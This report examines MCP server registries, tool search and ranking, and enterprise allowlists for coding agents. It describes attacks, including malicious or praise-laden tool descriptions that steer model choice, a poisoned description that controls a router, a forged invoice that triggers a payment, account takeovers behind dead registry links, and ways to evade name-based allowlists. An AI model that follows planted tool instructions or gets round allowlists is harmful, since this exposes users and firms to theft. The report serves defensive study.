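Public registries keep servers that are buggy or low quality, duplicate other servers, provide adult content, or have security vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities matter most for what agents can do. Malware is designed to cause harm, whereas a vulnerable server has a legitimate purpose but a flaw that someone else can exploit. For example, a payment server that sends money to the wrong account when an invoice number contains a hidden command would stay in the registry, even though it could cost a firm as much as malware would.

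The maintainers also tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because a community project has little capacity to moderate, and they warn that entries that break the policy may still be in the registry. Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it first to the site that hosts the package and then on the registry's GitHub page.

When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its record as "deleted", but other programs can still read the record. Subregistries may then drop the server from their own lists. The maintainers overwrite or erase a record only in extreme cases, for example if the record itself is unlawful. This procedure does not uninstall the server from computers that already have it.

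The rules on impersonation are not entirely consistent. The launch announcement gave impersonating a legitimate service as an example of a violation that users could report, and Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid publishers from falsely implying a connection with another company. However, the moderation policy does not list impersonation among its reasons for removal. The terms also say that the registry does not guarantee that a server is safe, and that users should judge for themselves whether each one suits their purpose.

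### What the working group counts as success

The registry's working group adopted its charter in April 2026. The group's mission is to help people and programs "discover, evaluate, and install servers with confidence". The charter has six success criteria. A body that controlled access to tools would measure other things, such as the examples in the right-hand column.

| Success criterion in the charter | What a body that controls access might measure |
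|---|---|
| The registry is available at least 99.9% of the time | How long a malicious server stays available after the first report |
| It lists most of the popular public servers | What share of the listed servers somebody has reviewed |
| `server.json` agrees with a related format, the Server Card | Whether entries describe a server's tools and the access they need correctly |
| Version 1 of the API is final and stable | What share of updates receive a new review |
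| At least one software kit helps developers read the registry | How many host applications block servers that the maintainers have removed |
| Active subregistries use its data | How many subregistries have review rules and apply them |

The first criterion allows the registry to be offline for about nine hours a year. No criterion limits malicious or vulnerable entries, and the list of current projects doesn't include moderation, although the group's remit covers moderation tools and reports from the community. The remit excludes ranking servers or choosing between them for users.

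These are sensible targets for a catalogue, but the second could conflict with stricter admission, because each popular server the maintainers turned away would lower the registry's coverage. The group's size also suits running a catalogue better than reviewing code. The charter names four current members and schedules a half-hour working session each week.

### The case for an open catalogue

One argument for this design is that a tool can be acceptable for one user and unacceptable for another. A general verdict on the payment server would either deny `create_payment` to the accounts department, which needs it, or imply that the tool was fine for the sales team too. The firm is better placed to decide because it knows its staff and their duties.

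This argument is strong for tools with legitimate uses and weak for malware, which hardly any user would knowingly install. The maintainers' rules partly reflect that difference by removing malware and keeping tools whose suitability depends on the user. Vulnerable servers are harder to judge, because a researcher may accept a flaw in a server that runs in a sealed test environment, but most people who install the server won't have one. The ban on hacking tools is stricter than the argument supports, because security testers use such tools legally with their clients' permission.

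Another argument is the time that review would take. If a reviewer needed two hours per server, reviewing the 19,388 public servers in Stein's study once would take about 38,800 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work for one person. Two hours is a modest allowance, given that Errico and colleagues recommend that companies combine automated and manual code review with checks on dependencies (the other software that a server relies on), malware, passwords left in the code, licences and the handling of data, and repeat all of this for every update.

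*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) presents storing only descriptions as a security advantage, because the official registry then holds no programs that an attacker could replace, and established sites such as npm already protect the code. This helps only against attacks on the registry itself. An attacker can still publish a harmful package on npm and list it in the registry with a harmless-looking description.

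Cognizant's *Neuro SAN and MCP* (2026) argues that tools and agents, rather than registries, should be responsible for security limits. A registry that tried to enforce them would need additional programs between agents and tools, which would make it slow and complicated. If it relied on publishers' own labels, the labels could be false or go out of date when the software changed. Cognizant has a commercial interest in this division of responsibility because its product lets each server act as a registry.

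The arguments about cost and differing users count against a registry that admits only approved servers, but they are much weaker against one that admits every server and publishes automated scan results beside each entry. Such a registry would remain open, and each company could decide which warnings to accept. The maintainers are considering some automation, including AI-based spam detection and community reporting of entries, but they leave code scanning to others.

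### Who reviews the code?

Model Context Protocol relies on package hosts and subregistries to moderate in more depth. But a subregistry might assume that npm has scanned a package, while a user assumes that the subregistry has checked the server, so nobody may have read the code. Errico and colleagues warn that an official listing can give "a false sense of security" to users, who may take it as a sign of approval. Two of the three work for security companies and the third for a firm that sells MCP infrastructure, and they cite no survey of what users believe. Still, the registry's name and its backing by Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft make that mistake understandable.

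Sites such as npm and PyPI, the main public site for Python code, scan packages, but malware still gets through. SafeDep reports that every copy of version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for connecting to language models, installed a program that steals passwords and gives an attacker access to the machine. It also found 19 npm packages containing a worm, which spreads itself to other packages. Developers publish MCP servers through the same sites, although neither case is specifically about an MCP server.

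These sites cannot scan a server that is available only remotely, so only a subregistry or the user can review it. Even a careful reviewer may see only the server's responses, because the program runs on the publisher's machines.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP systems and defences against them, gives registries and marketplaces the more demanding role of ensuring that servers are authentic, unaltered and traceable before any host application uses them. If they fail, the later parts of the system can work as intended and still cause harm, such as when a host application correctly starts a malicious payment server.

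Research has found that existing catalogues resemble directories. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes MCP.so and Cursor Directory as mainly for finding and indexing servers, while some other marketplaces also help users run them. The catalogues are large. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected servers from 17 marketplaces, including 45,340 entries from MCP World, which the Chinese company Baidu operates, and 17,858 from MCP.so.

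The most detailed evidence on the quality of public registries comes from *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025). Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025, shortly before the official registry opened. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, hold code, while MCP.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and PulseMCP link to code elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Li and Gao tested whether the links worked, searched the example settings on MCP.so for exposed passwords, and ran a program that looks for flaws and misleading tool descriptions.

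The four indexes contained 1,379 dead links. In 212 cases, the GitHub account behind the link no longer existed and anyone could register its name. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker could then take the name, recreate the missing project and receive visitors from the index, which would still show the original entry. Another 304 entries were open to a similar attack because their owners had renamed their accounts. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but only until somebody claims the old name.

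Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens among 5,659 example settings on MCP.so. Developers had published the tokens by mistake, and five still worked. Anyone who copied a working token could have altered the owner's projects. The scan of the four indexes also found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions.

Li and Gao carried out no attacks on the public, so these numbers measure opportunities for attack, not victims. They also do not directly describe the official registry, which requires proof of account ownership. This makes it harder to publish under another developer's name than in an index that accepts any link. However, the proof only covers the day of publication and does not show who controls the account a year later.

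### Can subregistries make up for it?

Defenders of the open design can reply that anyone who wants stricter rules can set up a subregistry. The official registry supplies the data and a common format, and each subregistry's operator chooses what to include. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Aggregators* gives the example of a marketplace that adds user ratings and security scans. A software company could run a subregistry for its customers, and a bank could run a much stricter one for its staff.

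Some subregistries appear to be stricter. According to its moderation policy, the official registry relies on subregistries such as the GitHub MCP Registry for more thorough moderation, though this is a partner's description and not an independent test. Doerrfeld (2026), in *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway*, also describes registries that vet software and manage it throughout its life, alongside directories with light moderation. Doerrfeld writes for Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, and argues that companies need a gateway in addition to any registry.

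Other catalogues require little more than the official registry does. Developers publish to MCPCentral with the same `mcp-publisher` program, logging in with a GitHub account and running a single command. These steps identify the publisher but do not test the code. MCP Servers, a directory of more than 9,800 servers, marks some entries as "official", which can help users avoid imitations. It also sells featured places to sponsors, and these show only that somebody paid for them.

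Li and Gao's results also show how much catalogues can differ, even when both only provide links. On MCP.so, 6.75% of links were dead and 209 entries were open to a takeover, compared with 0.14% of links and two entries on PulseMCP. Careful maintenance can evidently remove most of this risk, but it does not show whether the code behind a working link is safe.

The reply is therefore right that an open registry permits stricter ones, but it doesn't show that users will choose them. If a strict subregistry leaves out a server, a user can get it from a more permissive catalogue or install it directly from npm. A strict selection limits an agent only if something prevents the host application from connecting to other servers. A company can do this with a private registry and a list of approved servers.

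A subregistry's users also depend on the company behind it. In December 2025, Google Cloud introduced a catalogue where customers could find MCP servers and tools and switch them on or off. The company announced the end of this function in April 2026 and shut it down at the end of July (Google Cloud, *Cloud API Registry release notes*, 2025). For supported services, the MCP connection is now available as soon as a customer enables the service.

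### Package registries and app stores

The project's description compares the registry to an app store. The comparison fits the search page, where users browse software from many developers, but the registry doesn't have the control that Apple has over iPhone apps. Apple reviews apps and their updates before they appear in its App Store, and in most countries iPhone owners can install apps only from there. If Apple rejects an app, most iPhone owners therefore can't install it.

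| | Official MCP Registry | npm | Apple's App Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Descriptions and links | Code | Finished apps |
| Who can publish | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or domain | Anyone with an account | Registered developers whose apps pass review |
| Main check | The publisher's identity and the link to a package | Automated security scans | Review of each app and update |
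| Can users install the software another way? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

The official registry has more in common with npm, which also accepts software from the public without judging who should use it. But npm holds the code, so its operators can examine a package and stop distributing it, while the registry's maintainers can only change the record that points to the package. If they delete the entry for a malicious package, anyone who knows its name can still install it from npm. To stop new downloads there, npm's operators have to withdraw the package, which works even if the registry entry remains.

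App stores are also an imperfect model for safety. A reviewer who tests an app sees roughly what its users will see, but the effect of an MCP server depends on what other tools the agent has, what credentials it holds and what text it reads. The payment server could pass a thorough review and still send €1,240 to a fraudster because the assistant had read a forged invoice.

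## How listings and descriptions affect which tool an agent picks

An agent may not pick a sound payment server if other tools also fit the request. The model chooses among them by reading their definitions, which the tools' publishers write. It may never see some of the definitions, because many host applications now run a search first and show the model only the best matches. The official registry does not rank its entries, but host applications and subregistries do, and the models themselves tend to pick some tools over others.

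### All definitions at once, or a few at a time

The simplest method is to put every definition in the model's input. That works for the invoice assistant's four tools, but definitions are long. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of 58 tools from five servers, including those of GitHub and Slack, whose definitions take up about 55,000 text tokens before the user asks for anything. (Text tokens are the word fragments used to measure a model's input, not the credentials also called tokens.) At that rate, 500 tools would need about 474,000 text tokens. The dataset in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* contains 1.3 million tool specifications, which would need more than a billion text tokens at the same rate.

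Some agents hold back tool definitions and give the model a search tool instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several versions. Claude Code initially loads only a core group of its 43 tools. Another agent, Hermes, switches to search when the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would take up more than 10% of the model's input capacity.

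Products also differ in what the model sees before it searches. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model sees the name and description of a single held-back function, but not the details of its arguments. If the function belongs to an MCP server, the model sees only the server's name and description. A poor server description can therefore keep the model from finding any of that server's tools.

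### A search step by step

Suppose the firm's assistant now has 500 tools, nearly all of them held back, and the clerk asks it to settle Brandt's invoice. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a process that would run roughly as follows.

1. **Query.** The model writes a search, such as "Brandt invoice details".
2. **Comparison.** A search program compares the query with every tool's name, description and arguments. A keyword method gives points for shared words, and more points for rare ones. Other systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that "settle a bill" can match "pay an invoice" without a word in common.
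3. **Ranking.** The program sorts the tools by score.
4. **Cut-off.** It returns the first *k* tools on the sorted list. Anthropic's default is five.
5. **Loading.** The full definitions of those tools enter the model's input, and the model calls one of them or searches again.

Some systems add further stages. In one *Dynamic ReAct* (2025) design, the model writes several queries at once. The search collects 20 candidates for each query, removes duplicates and keeps at most five tools per application. The model then chooses which of these to load, usually fewer than five.

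If a search over 500 tools returns only the top five, the assistant doesn't see the other 495 after its first search. `create_payment` might rank ninth for "Brandt invoice details", behind tools that find, download and archive invoices. The assistant then lacks the definition it needs to write a payment call, although nobody at the firm decided to forbid payments. The tool's rank depends only on the wording of the query and the tool definitions.

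A second query, "pay supplier", could rank `create_payment` first. The model can also raise the limit on search results, which Anthropic lets it set as high as 10,000, the same as the maximum number of tools a developer can hold back in one request. Tools that a search has found stay available in later turns, so the number loaded grows as the conversation goes on. All 500 tools therefore belong to the assistant's declared action space, even if it only ever loads a dozen.

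Developers give agents ways to find tools left out of the initial selection because an agent that cannot find a necessary tool fails at its task. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested a router, a small model that selects which tools the agent sees. In one set-up, an agent missing a necessary tool could search the whole catalogue and, if that failed, request more tools up to twice.

### Accuracy falls as the list grows

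In most experiments, models choose less accurately from longer lists. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models each lost about 9 to 10 percentage points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a drop of 10 to 16 points over the same range, although the longer list almost always contained a suitable tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an experiment in which results worsened as the catalogue grew from 1 tool to 11,100. Anthropic says in its documentation, without giving data, that Claude's accuracy declines beyond 30 to 50 tools.

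Longer lists also make a search look better than it is. Take 58 tools, four of which suit the task. A program that picks 20 of them at random will include at least one suitable tool with a probability of

1 − (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.83.

A search that finds a suitable tool 90% of the time at this cut-off is therefore only slightly better than chance, and the model still has to pick from 20 tools.

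Task difficulty also contributes to the decline in accuracy with longer tool lists. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) grouped computer tasks by the number of tools available for them. Accuracy fell as that number rose, even for agents that worked only through the screen and had no MCP tools, so the tasks with more tools were harder. A fair test of list length has to keep the task the same and add irrelevant tools.

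Similar tools seem to make it especially hard for an agent to find the right one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results. Public catalogues have many near-duplicates, so a firm that connects its agent to a large catalogue may get worse results than a firm that picks twenty tools by hand.

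### What tool search gains and loses

In Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and it used 85% fewer text tokens. Anthropic does not name the test or give the size of the tool catalogue. Opus 4.5 gained much less than Opus 4, perhaps because stronger models handle long lists of tools better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

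According to the news site VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Tool search cut text token use by 47%, and accuracy stayed the same.

Rai, an independent researcher, ran a smaller but better documented comparison. Three openly available models worked on 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools, once with all the tool definitions and once with only those the router selected.

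| Model | Success with all 42 tools | Success with the router's selection | Text tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 26,602 → 15,099 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 16,779 → 10,439 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 74,608 → 35,547 |

All three models used far fewer text tokens, but only the weakest completed more tasks. It was also the only one with a statistically significant improvement on Rai's main measure, which combines success, text tokens and time. The router left out a necessary tool in 3 of the 119 tasks. Rai found that larger catalogues are harder because the search that supplied the router's candidates missed some of the necessary tools, so the router couldn't choose them.

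The number of tools a search returns also affects how often agents succeed. In *LiveMCPBench* (2025), returning one tool instead of five reduced the success rate from 78.95% to 64.21%. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search over 121 tools had a precision of 92.1% when it returned a single tool. The two results are compatible because finding one right tool is easier than finding every tool a task requires. For example, paying Brandt takes three tools, so a search that returns only `search_invoices` has found a right tool, but the agent still can't make the payment.

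### How far wording shifts the choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and changed the description of one. They ran each of 258 requests twice, so that each tool was listed first once. Adding one sentence claiming that the tool was the best and should have priority made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the unedited tool. Combining edits raised the ratio above eleven. Mentioning a well-known company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44% but made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B's.

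The provider with the plain description lost calls, but users were barely affected because the tools were identical. GPT-4.1 answered 81.0% of requests correctly when the descriptions matched and 78.9% when one description included the strongest sentence.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) also tested tools that differed in what they could do. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, a model received one request and two listings and had to call one of the tools. Praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by 28 points for nano.

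The order of the list mattered even more. With two identical listings, both models chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. But another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the second more often in an earlier exploratory test. Even a catalogue that doesn't rank its entries has to return them in some order, so it can't entirely avoid influencing the choice.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job, but only when the tool's limit was a number. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted files up to 2 GB. Across four tasks of this type, praise for the weaker tool raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. Mini's rose from 0% to 21% on the two tasks it received. Neither model ever chose a tool for the wrong region or language, however much praise the tool received.

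Wang's results are provisional because independent raters have not finished checking that the praise contains no factual claims. The results also cover only two small models and lists of two tools.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, found less influence from promotional wording. They took 50 real services in ten groups of five, and every service in a group could answer the same 100 requests. They rotated the order so that each service appeared first equally often. An unbiased model would choose each of the five services 20% of the time. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is the actual share of service *i*, the bias is

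δ = ½ Σ |*P<sub>i</sub>* − 0.2|,

which is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. It is 0 for an even spread and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same service. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so all of them had clear favourites, and most favoured the same services. The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the request. Promotional wording had little consistent effect.

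The difference in results probably comes from the method. Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations among 50 existing descriptions, which differ in many ways at once, while Faghih and Wang added praise and kept the rest the same. The two experiments are stronger evidence that praise can change an agent's choice. The correlations suggest that praise accounts for little of the difference between current services, though that could change once providers start writing for agents.

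Providers have a reason to praise their own tools. If praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ, a praised tool with one plain competitor gets κ / (κ + 1) of the calls. Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano, which gives 96%. If both providers add praise, each is back at 50% and neither gains, but a provider that then removed its praise would fall to 4%. Each provider therefore does better by praising its tool, whatever the other does.

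### Possible remedies

In Wang's exploratory tests, warning models in their instructions that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of them. The most useful change for nano was to show limits in separate fields and remove the sales text, which raised its correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from reducing the effect of praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary prose without praise.

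Wang recommends that registries use such fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order of results. Registries would still have to verify what providers enter in those fields, which Wang did not test.

Blankenstein and colleagues suggest a different remedy: a smaller model selects the tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one of them at random. In their test, the smaller model almost never selected an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice treats providers equally, which is a drawback if one is safer or more reliable than the rest.

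### Misleading and malicious descriptions

A malicious publisher can use the same methods to attract calls to a harmful tool. The tool's description can also contain instructions, which the model reads even if it never calls the tool. Wang cites a 2025 study in which Mo and colleagues wrote attractive, formally valid descriptions that made models prefer malicious tools. Defences in the prompt did not stop this. Wang also cites a 2026 study in which Shi and colleagues created malicious tool entries that defeated existing prevention and detection methods.

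The search stage can also be attacked. Rai found that a poisoned description could completely control a prompted language model used as a router. In that case, the manipulation happens before the agent sees any tools, so training the agent well offers little protection.

False claims may add little to the effect of praise. When Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to a description that already praised its tool, the tool's share of agents' picks hardly changed. A rule against false claims would therefore leave most of a description's influence in place.

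Scans at the time of listing can catch descriptions that contain recognisable attack text. Li and Gao's scan flagged 18 servers, but we can't tell from that how many it missed. A scanner has to get the tool definitions from the server or its code, and the server can send different ones after the scan. A scan for attack text also won't catch descriptions that only praise the tool. Flagging every poor description would be useless, since Hasan and colleagues, in another study that Wang cites, found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions.

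### Whether ranking can govern agents

Ranking influences what agents do. A host application that lists the safer of two payment tools first could change many choices without forbidding anything, and a marketplace that controls the order has considerable power over providers' income. But ranking is too weak to limit an agent, because it only makes an action less likely.

If the search returns `create_payment` unnecessarily in 1% of sessions, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 independent sessions is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. An agent looking for a way to pay, perhaps because a forged email told it to, will find the tool much sooner because it can search for a payment tool directly.

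A firm limits an agent's choice outright when it decides which tools the search covers. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates technical faults. Its agents may use only registered tools, and its registries record each tool's owner and scope and whether the tool is enabled. The system retrieves tools that suit the fault from the registered set. OpenAI also lets a host application run the search itself and return only the tools it chooses, so the application could check a user's role before it answers a query.

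The firm could use such a check to keep `create_payment` out of the sales team's assistant's search results, however well the tool's description matched the query. The assistant could still make payments by using `run_code` with the payment credential.

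## How organisations turn a catalogue into a list of approved tools

Filtering search results limits only the agents in one host application. If an employee installs another agent program, that program can connect to any server in a public registry, even if the firm filters the results its invoice assistant sees. To cover all its agents, the firm needs an approved list that applies to every host application.

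### What a catalogue lacks

The firm could start with a private registry, a catalogue that it runs itself and fills with servers it has reviewed. This alone doesn't limit anyone. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* compares such a registry to "a recommended vendor list", which buyers can consult before ordering from somebody else. To turn the catalogue into a limit, the firm has to add:

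- a default of refusal, so that a server without an entry does not run;
- a rule for recognising an entry, so that a program can tell whether the server on the clerk's computer is the one the firm reviewed;
- a program that applies the rule wherever a server can start, whether in a code editor, on the command line or in the cloud.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes separate advice on catalogues and on approved lists. *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* covers documentation, version numbers and health checks, which help agents find tools that work. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* is about restricting agents to approved tools. It warns against treating the registry as "a static document rather than an enforced control", because agents can then call unapproved tools directly.

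### How GitHub Copilot's controls developed

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose agents run in code editors, on the command line and in the cloud. In September 2025, GitHub began letting companies enter the address of a private registry and choose between two settings, at first only in a test version of the VS Code editor. Under "Allow all", the default, developers see the registry's servers as recommendations but can use any server. Under "Registry only", Copilot blocks every server not in the registry.

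The weak point was that Copilot recognised a local server by comparing only its ID with the registry. GitHub called this a known limitation and promised a stricter check in October, covering the command that starts the server, its arguments and its environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts).

When the controls reached the standard version of VS Code in November 2025, Copilot checked remote servers by name and address but still checked local servers by name alone. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* acknowledged that users could edit the configuration. GitHub advised companies with strict security requirements to list only remote servers. Visual Studio, another Microsoft editor, could already display the registry but let every server run under either setting. In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry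 based MCP allowlists* announced that the controls also covered Copilot's command-line program.

In August 2026, GitHub introduced a different method, in which administrators write the rules in a settings file that users cannot override. The file can list allowed servers (`allowedMcpServers`) and banned ones (`deniedMcpServers`). Each entry identifies a server by its address, the exact command that starts it or its name. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, Copilot blocks a server if the configuration is malformed or Copilot cannot verify it. If several layers of administration set rules, a server has to pass all of them. GitHub keeps name matching as a convenience but describes it as "not a security control", since users can rename servers.

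GitHub now recommends the settings file over the private registry. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* lists the registry method as a preview that is "not prioritized for development". *MCP private registry enforcement* adds that this method matches only names or IDs, so users can bypass it by editing configuration files. That seems to contradict the November announcement about remote addresses, but both describe only a name check for local servers.

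VS Code no longer uses the private registry to determine which servers can run when a company has set an approved list. Since version 1.145, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the editor blocks a server that is not on the list even if it is in the registry, and permits a listed server even if it is not in the registry. Developers can still use the registry to find servers.

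### Where the rules do not apply

An approved list works only in programs that read it. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* describes several ways to deliver the settings file, including copying it to each computer. With that method, a computer that does not receive the file has no restriction. If the file omits the list of allowed servers, it permits every server that no other rule bans. If the list is present but empty, it blocks everything except built-in servers.

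Some servers are exempt from these lists. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, administrators cannot block Copilot's own servers, such as the built-in GitHub server. In cloud sessions, the lists also do not apply to servers that a software project defines in its custom agent profiles. GitHub suggests using a firewall to block the domains that those servers need to start.

VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex agent, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft therefore turns both agents off by default when those settings apply. Since version 1.147, administrators can turn them back on, but the agents' sessions then run without Copilot's controls on MCP servers.

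Agents also have built-in tools that do not come from an MCP server. Copilot can run commands on the user's computer, much as the invoice assistant can with `run_code`, so a short approved list does not stop it from reaching other services. GitHub provides separate rules for commands, files and internet addresses, and a sandbox that can restrict both commands and local MCP servers.

Some gaps result from an administrator's choice. Amp, another coding agent, lets a company apply its registry to named users only. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* notes that the registry doesn't restrict anyone else. If the company named the accounts department but forgot the sales team, salespeople could still connect their assistant to any payment server.

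### Recognising an approved server

Suppose the firm distributes its invoice server as a package called `@firm/invoices-mcp` and also runs a copy at a web address. The firm has reviewed version 1.4.0. The clerk's settings call the server `invoices`, which is only a label the clerk can change. The command `npx` downloads an npm package and starts it.

| Rule | Entry on the approved list | The clerk relabels the approved server `bills` | The clerk labels a different server `invoices` | The programmers release version 1.5.0 |
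|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `invoices` | Does not run | Runs | Runs without a new review |
| Address | `https://mcp.firm.example/invoices` | Runs | Does not run | Runs once it is installed at that address |
| Package name | `@firm/invoices-mcp` on npm | Runs | Does not run | Runs without a new review |
| Exact command, newest version | `npx @firm/invoices-mcp@latest` | Runs | Does not run | Runs without a new review |
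| Exact command, fixed version | `npx @firm/invoices-mcp@1.4.0` | Runs | Does not run | Does not run until the firm changes the entry |

The name rule blocks an approved server under a new name and admits an unapproved server under an approved name, although an honest user may never notice the second problem. Cline, another coding agent, uses this rule for local servers. A list of names can prevent accidental use of an unapproved server, but it does little against someone who wants to use one or a malicious program that can edit the settings.

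An address rule identifies where a connection goes, but not which program answers there. Copilot also accepts wildcards, so an entry for `https://mcp.firm.example/*` covers every server later added under that address. Copilot converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so that a user can't evade a ban on `evil.example` by writing it as `%65vil.example`, which leads to the same place.

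Amp identifies local servers by package name and accepts any version of an approved package. Approving `@firm/invoices-mcp` once covers versions 1.4.0, 1.5.0 and every later release. This saves work for the reviewer and the users, but relies on the publisher to keep the package safe.

Copilot's exact-command rule can pin a tool to one version, but it doesn't require this. GitHub's example file allows `@playwright/mcp@latest`, the newest version of the Playwright browser server. A company that copied this entry would accept each update without another review.

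A command can also start different code without its text changing. Some environment variables make Node, the program that runs JavaScript packages, load extra code when it starts. Anthropic says Claude Code ignores environment variables when it compares commands with the approved list. Amp refuses to start a server whose settings include variables known to change what runs. It also blocks options that add packages or fetch them from another source. GitHub had promised to check environment variables in 2025, but the command rule it now documents covers only the command and its arguments.

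One list can mix rules of different strength. In VS Code, if the list contains any command rule, every local server must match a command rule, and a matching name is no longer enough. Likewise, if the list contains any address rule, every remote server must match an address rule. A firm that lists addresses for its remote servers but only names for its local ones therefore still relies on the weaker name check for servers that run on employees' computers.

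### Changes after approval

The Postmark impersonation shows how the choice of approval rule can affect whether an attack succeeds. Postmark says that the attacker built trust over 15 versions of the `postmark-mcp` package before adding code that secretly copied emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the change to version 1.0.16. A company that had approved the package by name, or had allowed its newest version, would have accepted the malicious update, while one that had approved only version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code, at least until a reviewer considered the next version.

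Errico and colleagues, who want companies to review every update, also recommend pinning versions and blocking direct installation from npm, PyPI and public catalogues. Companies that follow this advice will have frequent reviews to do, because servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers, or about four updates per server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that between the first and latest versions of the servers it followed, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. An approval based on the first version would therefore still match fewer than half of the original tools.

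A company that locks a tool to one version also keeps any security flaw that a later version repairs. It has to review urgent security fixes quickly or accept the risk of running old code.

Even a fixed version does not guarantee the same behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded how 59 tools responded to test calls, then repeated the calls after 24 hours and after 22 days. Between the two repeats, the researchers had to reinstall four npm servers. They installed the same versions, but three tools then behaved differently, including two that work with files. Changed dependencies were probably the cause, since fixing a server's version does not necessarily fix the versions of the packages it relies on.

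Four other tools, including a weather forecast, depended on outside services and had already changed within 24 hours. Repeating stored test calls can reveal a change that isn't reflected in a version number, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter, because a changed forecast may only mean that the weather has changed.

A firm also cannot use the official registry to detect changes to tools because, as *Same Name, Different Server* points out, the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions. The firm can instead save the server's response to `tools/list` during the review and compare later responses with it. This would show whether the payment provider had added a `cancel_payment` tool to its remote server, but not whether it had changed the code behind an unchanged definition.

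*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of a registry, found that organisations miss too many changed descriptions if they save time by rechecking mainly the servers that have changed often. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact content that somebody reviewed and regularly checking all the other servers too.

Some companies reduce the problem by running the servers themselves. Errico and colleagues propose keeping them on central systems and banning local servers unless security staff have specifically approved them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its own similar arrangement in *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026). It considers local servers a security liability because each employee chooses the software and its updates. If the firm ran the server at `https://mcp.firm.example/invoices`, only its own staff could change the program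 there, so an address rule would be much safer, though the firm would still have to review their changes.

Removing a server from the list also takes time to take effect. GitHub says that new settings reach running clients within about an hour, or immediately after a restart. AWS describes clients that fetch the approved list at startup, typically check it again every 24 hours, and stop any server that is no longer on it. A malicious server could therefore keep running for most of a day after an administrator removes its entry.

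### When several lists apply

Large companies may set rules in more than one place. Copilot can receive them from GitHub, from the system that manages the company's computers, or from a file on one computer. A server may run only if every list of allowed servers includes it and no list of banned servers does. If *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A<sub>n</sub>* are the lists of allowed servers and *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D<sub>m</sub>* are the lists of banned ones, the permitted set is

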